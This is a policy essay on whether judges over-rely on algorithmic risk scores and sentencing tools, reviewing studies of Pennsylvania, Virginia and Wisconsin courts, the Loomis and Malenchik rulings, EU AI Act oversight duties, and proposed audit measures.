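Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) in which people predicted reoffending and then saw an algorithm's advice. They changed their predictions in 7% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the person already agreed with the algorithm, so it does not show that people were almost independent of the advice.

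Very different groups of people could produce the same 7%. In this invented example, each group makes 1,000 predictions and changes 70, always towards the advice.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the algorithm at first | 700 | 900 |
| Disagreed at first | 300 | 100 |
| Switched to the advice | 70 | 70 |
| Share of disagreements that ended in a switch | 23% | 70% |
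| Final override rate | 23% | 3% |

When they disagreed with the algorithm, people in group A mostly kept their own view, while people in group B mostly gave theirs up. The 7% figure therefore shows that the advice changed few predictions overall, but it doesn't show that people resisted the advice when they disagreed with it.

The figure may also have been low because participants made their own predictions before seeing the advice. People who commit to an answer first tend to rely less on bad advice, but a judge who finds the score already in the file has not committed to one.

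Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, compared people who received algorithmic recommendations with a control group without them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the recommendations made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's. When participants departed from the algorithm, they were wrong more often than right. For example, if people working alone were right in 60 cases out of 100, people with advice in 65, and the algorithm in 70, anyone who copied the algorithm would get five more cases right than the people who used it as advice.

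Judges might do better than the participants in experiments that compare people with risk tools, because judges have more information. In many of these experiments, the participants are laypeople recruited online, who read a short description containing the same facts the algorithm uses, such as age and criminal record, so they can't notice anything the algorithm has missed. But the descriptions also leave out much that could mislead a judge. Goel and colleagues, whom Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, argue that experiments make human predictions look more accurate than they would be in court, because real judges must also deal with police reports, victim impact statements and unstructured clinical assessments.

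People also predict reoffending better when they get feedback. Laypeople did relatively well in an experiment by Dressel and Farid (2018), who told them immediately whether each prediction was right. People did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. A sentencing judge may wait years to find out whether someone reoffended, or never find out.

Green and Chen also found that algorithmic advice reduced false predictions of reoffending for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. Government Technology reports that seeing a tool's predictions made people in their research give risk more weight, apparently without realising it. If judges react the same way, asking them whether a score affected their decision won't reveal the change.

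These experiments are valuable because their control groups show how often people agree with a recommendation they haven't seen, which court statistics usually can't show. But participants' decisions don't send anyone to jail, and participants aren't blamed for mistakes. A participant who rejects a high score and turns out to be wrong loses at most a small payment, and so has less reason than a judge to play safe by following the advice. The experiments could therefore understate deference in court.

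### When the advice is a number of months

A suggested sentence, unlike a prediction of reoffending, gives the judge a starting number for the penalty. The experiments on anchoring are the best guide to how that number is likely to affect her decision.

*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, examined how irrelevant numbers influence legal experts' sentencing decisions. If an irrelevant number can shift an expert's sentence towards it, a judge can't escape a sentencing tool's influence just by deciding that the tool is unreliable.

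The size of the effect in such an experiment doesn't carry over directly to a sentencing tool. An irrelevant number should have no influence, so any effect it has is a mistake. But a figure based on similar past cases may contain useful information, and a judge who goes from six months to nine after seeing it could be correcting a sentence that was unusually light. To show that the change was a mistake, a researcher would have to know that the figure was wrong.

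Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied sentencing guidelines using errors in calculating the recommendations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count their results among the evidence for anchoring in real courts. Suppose the guidelines recommend 12 months for a burglary, but someone adds up the worksheet wrongly and the judge sees 18. If judges impose 12 months on average when the sum is right and 15 in otherwise identical cases with the error, the error has moved the average sentence halfway to the wrong number. Some of those judges may have started from 18 and adjusted downwards, while others may have copied 18 without checking the sum.

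This comes close to a test with deliberately wrong advice, and it involves real sentences. The advice came from a paper worksheet that judges had good reason to trust. Software that proposes a sentence could have a similar effect, but a judge who can't see its calculation is less likely to find an error than one who can add up the worksheet again.

### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

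Judges' accounts of their own decisions need checking against what they do, because a judge can sincerely describe a careful weighing of the evidence that had little to do with the result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail, including the charge and the defendant's record, employment and local ties, but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a simple rule using only two factors best fit the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants.

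When Pruss studied Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, she could compare judges' accounts with the state sentencing commission's data on what they did. She interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with probation officers and current and former commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision. The commission's data were consistent with these accounts, since judges had not changed how often they ordered pre-sentence reports after the tool was introduced.

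The sample is small, since only 17% of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. But she thinks her interviewees probably knew more about risk assessment than most of their colleagues, because people interested in a subject are more willing to talk about it. Some judges gave their ignorance of the tool as a reason for declining. If the better-informed judges ignored the tool, the others probably didn't follow it closely.

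The tool gives judges very little to follow. It adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions to produce a score from 0 to 18, but judges see only a small box on the sentencing form, not the score. For defendants with a low or high score, the box reads "Additional Information", which is a recommendation to seek a fuller report. For everyone else, it reads "NA". A judge who sees "Additional Information" can't tell whether the tool rated the defendant as low or high risk.

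An earlier version showed the score and where it fell among other people's scores. The commission removed both after years of public hearings at which activists, lawyers and academics warned that the tool could worsen racial bias. The removal protected defendants from judges who might give a high score too much weight, but it also took away most of what a judge might have wanted to know. One judge told Pruss that it would be better "if they said high, moderate, or low, to be honest".

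The most common reason judges gave for ignoring the tool was that they didn't find it useful. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Judges already had their own habits for ordering pre-sentence reports. Some ordered one in every case that went to trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half had a low opinion of the reports, since in many counties a judge could get the same information by talking to the defendant.

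These habits would make an override rate almost meaningless. Suppose the tool recommends getting more information in 100 cases before each of two judges, and neither judge reads its recommendation. One orders a report every time and the other never does. The first judge's override rate would be 0% and the second's would be 100%.

Many judges didn't know where the box was. Several asked Pruss to show them, and one, who didn't believe the county was using such a tool, telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two misunderstood the tool in some way, such as by thinking it displayed risk scores. The commission had planned six months of training, but its staff said the pandemic derailed the campaign. Training may not have helped much, since one judge was attending an online education session in the background while talking to Pruss.

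Judges also had objections of principle, though these usually came second. About half worried that a formula ignores the defendant's humanity, and others worried about racial bias or trusted their own experience over any tool. One said at the very start of the conversation that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But many of the same judges wanted more data when sentencing, and most said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines. Pruss therefore rejects general distrust of algorithms as the explanation for the result. Even judges who championed other risk tools found this one of little use.

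At least one judge's objection was well considered and gave a good reason to override the tool's recommendation, though a court might count it as resistance to technology. The judge told Pruss that they would not let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so". Ordering a report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant who would have gone home after sentencing may spend that time in jail.

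Pruss has campaigned against using such technology in criminal justice, and she acknowledges that her position shaped the questions she wanted to pursue. It might also have affected which complaints she heard, but it can't easily explain why supporters of risk assessment also ignored the tool, or why the commission's data agreed with her findings.

### Whether experience beats the score

Experienced judges in Pennsylvania often said that a risk tool might help their younger colleagues but that they didn't need one. Seven of the 15 thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'. The Malaysian defence lawyer Hamid Ismail warned that young magistrates would accept the software's advice without question. Pruss's interviews can't test either claim, because only two of her judges had served for two years or less.

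Research on bail suggests that some experienced judges' confidence is justified. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found that a minority made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations. Both these judges and those who did worse than the algorithm used information beyond the score, but only the better judges picked out the information that mattered. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

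Judges can also be inconsistent in applying their own standards. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict what New York's bail judges would decide, the model did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. It reproduced their usual approach without the day-to-day variation in their decisions. A judge who overrides a score may be drawing on experience, or on something about the defendant that would not have swayed her the day before.

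### What Virginia's judges told a survey

Judges in Virginia described working much more closely with their tool. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2018) reports on a questionnaire sent to all 161 of the state's circuit court judges, who handle felony cases. Of these, 85 replied between November 2017 and January 2018. The table gives approximate shares.

| What Virginia's judges said | Share |
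|---|---|
| Risk should count when sentencing drug and property offenders | 8 in 10 |
| Familiar or very familiar with the tool | 8 in 10 |
| Always or almost always consider its result | Half |
| Usually consider its result | A third |
| Rely equally on the tool and their own experience | Half |
| Rely mainly on their own experience | A third |
| More alternatives to custody would change their sentencing | Three-quarters |

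These answers are hard to reconcile with the court records. Stevenson and Doleac found that after the first two years, the tool's recommendation usually made no detectable difference to people near the cut-off. Yet more than a decade later, most judges who answered the survey said they usually or always considered it.

Both could be true. A judge may look at the checkbox every time, find that it matches the sentence she already had in mind, and impose that sentence. When it doesn't match, she may consider it and decide that the offence matters more. But the survey probably overstates the tool's importance somewhat. Judges who never look at the form had less reason to answer questions about it, and the chief justice of Virginia had written a covering letter encouraging judges to take part. Although the survey was anonymous, a judge might have hesitated to admit ignoring something the state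 had required for 15 years.

One judge was openly dismissive of the risk scores, writing, "Frankly, I pay very little attention to the worksheets," and adding, "I also don't go to psychics." The same judge relied on the sentencing guidelines, which are also a formula. A judge who scorns risk scores may still closely follow other calculated recommendations.

Virginia judges varied widely in how often they gave alternatives to incarceration. In fiscal 2016, according to Garrett and Monahan, individual judges gave them to between 7% and 85% of the people the tool rated low-risk, and to between 0% and 60% of higher-risk people, whom the tool doesn't recommend for alternatives. A judge who gives alternatives to 60% of higher-risk people is lenient regardless of the tool's advice, so the fact that she often agrees with it in low-risk cases would be poor evidence that she defers to it. Some of the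 most extreme rates may come from judges with few cases.

A shortage of programmes is one innocent explanation for overrides, and the survey supports it more directly than the official figures could. Seven in ten judges rated the local alternatives to custody as less than adequate, and another 5% called them virtually non-existent. One judge reported a 13-week wait for a first appointment with the local mental health service. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews, also found that the availability of programmes affected how judges used Virginia's tool.

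Garrett and Monahan also asked about requiring judges to give a written reason when they refuse an alternative for a low-risk offender. About six in ten judges thought this would lead to more alternatives, but two-thirds opposed the requirement. One estimated that each explanation would take 3 to 10 minutes and called this "an unnecessary drag" on the courts. A judge who would change a sentence because of so little writing can't have held strongly to the original one, though she might only be avoiding the paperwork. In *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*, Monahan, Metz and Garrett treat the judges' opposition as one of the survey's main findings.

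Virginia had given judges little training in using the tool. New judges received a 26-slide presentation before taking office, and two of the slides covered risk assessment. Those slides described following the tool's recommendation as discretionary, which is accurate but doesn't help judges decide when to follow it.

Judges elsewhere also seem to prefer using scores to reduce punishment. Garrett and Monahan cite a survey by Chanenson and Hyatt (2016) of a non-representative sample of 137 judges in 37 states. The judges favoured using risk assessment to release low-risk people more than using it to imprison high-risk ones, and many believed their own judgment was more accurate than a statistical tool. A judge with these views would follow lenient recommendations and override severe ones, so her override rate would depend heavily on which kind she received.

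### Scores as a justification

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges at bail hearings sometimes invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They did so under pressure from heavy caseloads, the law's competing demands and public scrutiny. Stevenson and Doleac had suspected that some Virginia judges used low scores as cover for leniency. In both accounts, judges use the score to defend decisions they may have reached without it.

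This makes it harder to detect deference from judges' written reasons. Suppose a judge decides to detain a man because of the charge, then notices that the tool rated him high-risk and cites the rating in her reasons. In the next case, she detains a woman with a low rating and doesn't mention it. Someone reading only the reasons would think the tool had influenced the first decision but not the second, when it had influenced neither.

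Interviews with Malaysian magistrates could be especially informative because their tool suggests an actual sentence. In June 2025, the University of Sydney announced a project with the University of Malaya to conduct such interviews and learn whether judges and magistrates trust the system and whether they feel it enhances or undermines their discretion. The announcement included no findings. The answers will be more useful if researchers can compare them with the sentences magistrates imposed, as Virginia's records allow for judges there.

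### Lawyers who didn't use the software

*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which American public defenders, who represent defendants unable to pay for their own defence, received software that predicted their clients' sentences. Although the lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, they used the software so little that the researchers couldn't measure whether it affected sentencing.

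Poor accuracy doesn't explain this, because the software predicted sentences better than the lawyers did in tests. When Abrams and colleagues interviewed the lawyers, they were reluctant to change how they worked and doubted that the benefits would justify the effort. Some also distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had about the client, even when its predictions were more accurate than their own. This is natural, because a lawyer who has spent an hour with a client can easily name facts that the software lacks. It is harder to tell whether those facts would improve the prediction.

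Abrams and colleagues report that ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust. Long before that, Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) attacked Abrams for asking public defenders to help test predictive software on defendants, arguing that lawyers can't risk a client's interests for an experiment. A lawyer who accepts that argument would refuse to use even an accurate predictor until someone had shown that it did no harm.

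The experiment with public defenders is better evidence about whether lawyers adopt such tools than about whether judges defer to them. Unlike judges, public defenders owe loyalty to one client, and those in the experiment had to choose to use the software. A judge in Virginia finds the recommendation printed just below the guidelines sentence, and a Malaysian magistrate may hear the tool's figure announced in open court. People can neglect a program they have to seek out and still be influenced by a number they can't avoid seeing.

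### Do judges rely on the tools too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on automated systems or treat them as "cognitive shortcuts". They think the declining influence of Virginia's tool should ease fears of automation bias. This is a reasonable reading for the tools they reviewed. Pennsylvania's judges, for example, barely knew what their tool recommended, so they could not have relied on it heavily.

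Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite high override rates, but judges can produce these by ignoring a tool. They also write that judges who saw the PSA in the Wisconsin trial followed it 70% of the time. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' figures, 70% is how often the judge agreed with the recommendation without seeing it, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi apparently mistook unaided agreement for compliance, which is an easy error to make. The true effect of seeing the PSA was still modest.

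A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration to 0.63 times their previous level. If courts had been incarcerating half of all defendants, this would lower the share to about 39%. That is a substantial change for the 11% of defendants who would avoid incarceration, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. The finding calls for caution mainly because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Even if the effect were real, it would show that the tools influenced decisions, not that judges relied on them too much.

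Judges in Wisconsin could have deferred to the PSA even though it brought no clear improvement. If they replaced their own decisions with recommendations that were about equally good, the number of mistakes would stay about the same. The small change in how often decisions matched the recommendation is better evidence against deference, but it comes from a single county.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge most of these limits. They note that high-quality studies cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States, and that researchers need to follow judges for longer. They add that workload and individual ways of thinking affect how people respond to automated advice. A judge with ten cases a day might check a recommendation that she would accept unread if she had sixty.

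Their conclusion also applies to only one kind of advice. American risk tools mostly give judges a category, a score or a tick, which judges have found easy to ignore because they already know most of the facts behind it. A suggested sentence of ten months does more of the judge's work, and could pull her own sentence toward that number even if she rejects it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review does not cover language models that draft reasons for decisions, because it excluded studies mainly about generating documents. Pennsylvania's judges could ignore a box marked "Additional Information" without any extra work, but a judge who rejects a finished draft has to write the decision herself. The busiest judges would therefore have the strongest reason to accept the draft.

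## What the law and oversight bodies require

Most legal rules on algorithms in court require the judge to remain free to disagree with the advice. A judge who defers without checking the advice still has that freedom, so a court can comply with such a rule even if none of its judges check. Detecting this requires a rule that produces some evidence of how judges used the advice.

### Two American judgments

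The Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) concerned a 20-year-old who pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. His probation report gave him 41 points on the LSI-R questionnaire, which put him in the high-risk category, and a second questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The trial judge mentioned both results twice and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

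The Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence, holding that such scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it. It also found that other evidence independently supported the sentence, including his record and his offending while on probation. The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* reported that judges may use scores to tailor a penalty but not as aggravating or mitigating factors in setting its length. Under that rule, a low score is not a mitigating factor that can shorten a sentence. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2010), a man convicted of child molesting complained that the judge had not counted his relatively low score in his favour.

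It can be hard to tell how a judge used a score. The transcript of Malenchik's hearing lacked punctuation, so the Supreme Court could not tell whether the judge had called the risk of reoffending "quite high according to the LSIR", or had called it quite high and then cited the scores in planning treatment. The first reading comes close to using the score to aggravate the sentence. The court did not decide which reading was correct, because the sentence had enough other support.

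That test leaves judges plenty of room to defer to the score. The law allowed a total sentence of two to seven and a half years, and a record like Malenchik's could have justified four years as easily as six. If the judge had raised the sentence from four years to six because of the score, the other evidence would still have supported the longer sentence.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's leading case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered both the use of the COMPAS tool in sentencing and its secrecy. Prosecutors alleged that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The pre-sentence report included a warning that the scores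 were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court answered that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history on which the score partly rested. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him. The court said that a score based on group data might violate his rights if it decided the sentence, but not if it was one factor among many. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court said that doing so made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the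 judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

The court then set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any pre-sentence report that includes COMPAS must list these limits and warn the judge that:

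- the company treats the formula as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk
- the comparison is with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
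- the developers intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The limits are not entirely clear, because the court also approved using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is itself a decision about whether to imprison them. In a separate opinion meant to clarify the ruling, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. The difference matters in principle, but a transcript may not show which of the two a judge did.

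The main evidence that the judge in Loomis's case had not relied on the COMPAS score was the judge's own statement. At a hearing after Loomis had challenged the sentence, the judge said that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. The judge may have been right, since the report listed 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, but he had never had to decide the sentence without the score.

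The rule's main weakness is that a sentence is easier to challenge when the judge openly discusses the score. A judge who lets the score settle the sentence but cites only the criminal record gives the defence almost nothing to appeal. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

The written warnings can't be used to detect deference either, because they are the same whatever the judge does with the score. Justice Abrahamson, in another separate opinion, would have required judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, its weaknesses and its relevance to the defendant. This would at least give an appeal court something specific to examine. It would also be demanding, and a trial judge with a full caseload is unlikely to manage it better than her own court did. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS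 worked and got few answers, yet they had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

Both judgments bind trial judges in their own states, and appeal courts enforce them. There is no national ruling. The State of Wisconsin (2017) urged the US Supreme Court not to hear Loomis's case, arguing that the issue was new and other courts needed time to consider it. The Court declined the case in June 2017.

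### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the companies that make a tool and the organisations that use it. The Act's list of high-risk systems, as reproduced by SpringLex, includes AI intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases, which qualifies for no exemption because it is so close to the decision. Software that suggests a prison term is at least as close. A fixed points checklist is harder to classify because it may not meet the Act's definition of AI. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation, so the official reading could still change.

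Article 14 of the Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

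The Act goes further than *Loomis* because it mentions automation bias explicitly and requires the maker to account for it in the system's design. It mentions no other cognitive bias, though, and anchoring may matter more when the AI recommends a sentence in months.

Awareness of automation bias is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the screen displays a warning, but not whether the judge had it in mind when sentencing. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on makers, the law doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it. For instance, a maker can improve the screen but can't control how many cases the court schedules each day.

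None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes court tools. The lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The change became law on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

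The high-risk rules don't immediately apply to a system put into service before the new date, unless its maker significantly changes the design. If the system is intended for public authorities, the maker and the user have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A court that wanted to delay the oversight rules as long as possible would therefore have a reason to install its software in 2027 and avoid significant design changes.

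The Omnibus also softened a training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. A short slide presentation might meet the new requirement, but it would do little to prepare a judge to spot a bad recommendation.

Once the oversight duties apply, national regulators will enforce them. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 74.8*, the regulators for court tools must be data protection authorities or bodies that meet the same conditions, and their work must not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. They could demand the maker's evidence that its interface supports oversight, but they probably couldn't ask a judge why his last fifty sentences had all matched the software's recommendations. Judicial independence is a good reason for this limit, but the limit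 means that regulators can inspect nearly everything except a judge's deference to the software.

Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the regulator, which must obtain them from the system's maker or user if necessary. An equality body, for example, could check whether judges follow harsh recommendations more often for some groups than for others, provided the court has kept each recommendation with the sentence.

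UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and the 2026 framework from the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, are advisory and bind judges only if a court or legislature adopts them. The same is true of recommendations from the Leveson review of the criminal courts in England and Wales.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The least demanding policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, others emphasise human discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rest on the untested assumption that people can check the algorithms. If they can't, the rule does harm, because officials can justify adopting a faulty tool by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work. The tool's maker and the agency using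 it can then blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Under *Loomis*, judges are warned that risk scores may be too high for minority defendants, but not by how much. If a Black defendant scores eight out of ten, a judge could treat the score as a seven, a five or an eight, and the warning gives no basis for choosing. The state could have investigated the problem by validating the tool on its own offenders. Instead, the court allowed judges to keep using the scores and left each judge to decide how to correct them.

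The reply, which both American judgments support, is that a defendant has other protections. The judge can reject the score, must give reasons, and can be reversed on appeal. Virginia judges override about half of their tool's recommendations for an alternative sentence, so they do not seem to approve whatever they receive. A bad tool does little damage if judges ignore it, though it may look more legitimate than it should.

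However, discretion protects defendants only if judges use it in the right cases, and the evidence here supports Green's view. In the Wisconsin bail trial, commissioners who saw the recommendation followed it slightly more often without clearly getting better at recognising when it was wrong. Requiring judges to give reasons and allowing appeals should prevent sentences that only a risk score could justify. These safeguards do much less when a score adds a year to a sentence within a range the criminal record already supports, especially as a defendant in Wisconsin has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the judge relied on an improper factor.

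Green proposes that the main check take place before an agency adopts a tool. The agency would have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and could use it only after public review and approval. This is a better time to look for systematic errors, because one study can find a bias that no judge could detect from her own cases.

American experience suggests that neither stage of Green's proposal is easy. Dane County commissioned the kind of trial the proposal calls for, but adopted the scores before the final results were in. Pennsylvania's public hearings led its sentencing commission to take the score off the form, which met one objection to the tool but left judges with little to use. The proposal would have required Pennsylvania to show that the stripped-down version still helped judges, and it seems unlikely that the state could have.

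Approval in advance also can't show how judges will behave three years later, when the novelty has worn off or the caseload has doubled. Courts would still need to check how judges use a tool, even if they had good reason to adopt it.

### What courts could require instead

Six measures would give a court or an outside reviewer more to work with than a rule that the judge decides.

| Measure | What it could detect | Main cost | What it would miss |
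|---|---|---|---|
| Record the recommendation beside the sentence | How often judges depart, and in which direction | Small where case files are electronic | Why they agree |
| Record a provisional sentence before showing the advice | Judges who change their minds, and by how much | An extra step, and more appeals | Judges who guess what the tool will recommend |
| Written reasons for following as well as departing | Judges who can't connect the advice to the case | A few minutes per case | Reasons written to fit a copied figure |
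| Disclosure to the defence | Wrong facts and faulty calculations | Lawyers' time, and makers' trade secrets | Deference to a score with no visible error |
| Audits by judge and by group of defendants | Unusual or unequal patterns | Staff, and years of data | The cause of a pattern |
| Published figures | Changes over time, and gaps in the records | Small once the records exist | Anything the court didn't record |

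Recording the recommendation comes first because most of the other measures depend on it. Asking the judge for a provisional sentence before showing the recommendation is the most informative of the six measures, since it shows whether that judge moved towards the tool. Software like Malaysia's could easily do this by withholding its figure until the magistrate had entered her own. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require European makers to include this step, but it would fit the instruction to provide suitable interface tools. In Wisconsin, the court would have to separate the COMPAS report from the pre-sentence report and withhold it until the judge had read the rest.

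Judges would have reason to dislike recording a provisional sentence before seeing the software's recommendation. If the file shows that a judge started at six months, saw a recommendation of twelve and imposed nine, the defence will ask what justified the extra three months. That is a fair question, but a judge who expects it may record a vague range, or a higher first figure than she has in mind. A court could encourage honesty by sealing the provisional sentences and using them only for research, but that would deny the defendant the best evidence that the software had lengthened his sentence. Sealing them for a trial period seems the better choice, at least until the court knows how much the recommendations affect sentences.

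Writing reasons would take less time than some judges fear. One Virginia judge guessed that explaining a refusal to follow the tool would take 3 to 10 minutes. At that pace, writing reasons for all 4,225 offenders assessed in fiscal 2025, whether or not the judge followed the recommendation, would take 211 to 704 hours statewide. Divided among 161 judges, the number who received the survey, that is 1.3 to 4.4 hours each per year.

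The quality of those reasons is a bigger problem than the time. An auditor could search for judges who paste the same paragraph into every case, but varied wording is no longer good evidence of thought, because a judge can ask a language model for a new paragraph each time.

Disclosure can help a defendant find a different kind of failure, an error in the score's inputs or formula. Loomis could see the answers that went into his score, so he could have noticed if a clerk had entered 12 arrests instead of two, but he couldn't see the formula and would have missed a program that counted every arrest twice. A state can avoid the conflict over trade secrets by building or buying a tool with published weights. Even then, disclosure may draw more attention to the score, because once both lawyers have it, they will argue about it in front of the judge, as the prosecutor did in Loomis's case.

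Auditing an individual judge's override rate takes several years of data. Virginia's tool recommended an alternative for about 2,070 people in fiscal 2025, which is roughly 13 per judge if the state still has about 161. If a judge's long-run override rate is 50%, chance alone could easily produce a rate between about 23% and 77% in a year with 13 cases. Five years of cases would narrow that range to between about 38% and 62%, but dividing them by the defendant's race would widen it again. A chief judge who confronted colleagues over a single year's figures would mostly be reacting to chance. Statewide comparisons between groups of defendants are much more reliable.

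Published figures would be most useful if the court also withheld the recommendation from the judge in a small random share of cases and reported how often the sentence matched it anyway. Defendants might object to chance deciding what the judge sees, though the objection is weaker where nobody has shown that the tool improves sentences.

Wisconsin's corrections department has published a figure that a court could be tempted to treat as a target for overrides. The department predicted that its staff would disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool can't take into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted this prediction in *Loomis* but didn't turn it into a quota for judges.

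Suppose a chief judge required judges to override 10% of AI recommendations. A judge who had followed all 200 recommendations she received this year could meet the target by adding a week to 20 twelve-month sentences. Twenty people would spend an extra week in prison, and she would not have corrected any errors. Administrators could also meet the target without any judge changing a sentence, by narrowing the range that counts as agreement.

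A minimum override rate of 10% would be the wrong target even for an honest judge, unless the tool happened to make mistakes in exactly 10% of cases. A judge who reviewed 200 recommendations would have to override at least 20. If only 6 were bad, she would have to reject at least 14 good ones. If 60 were bad, she could meet the target and still leave 40 uncorrected. A maximum override rate would be worse, because the easiest way to stay below it is to stop checking. If a court wants to hold judges to a number, their scores on training files with planted errors would be harder to game.
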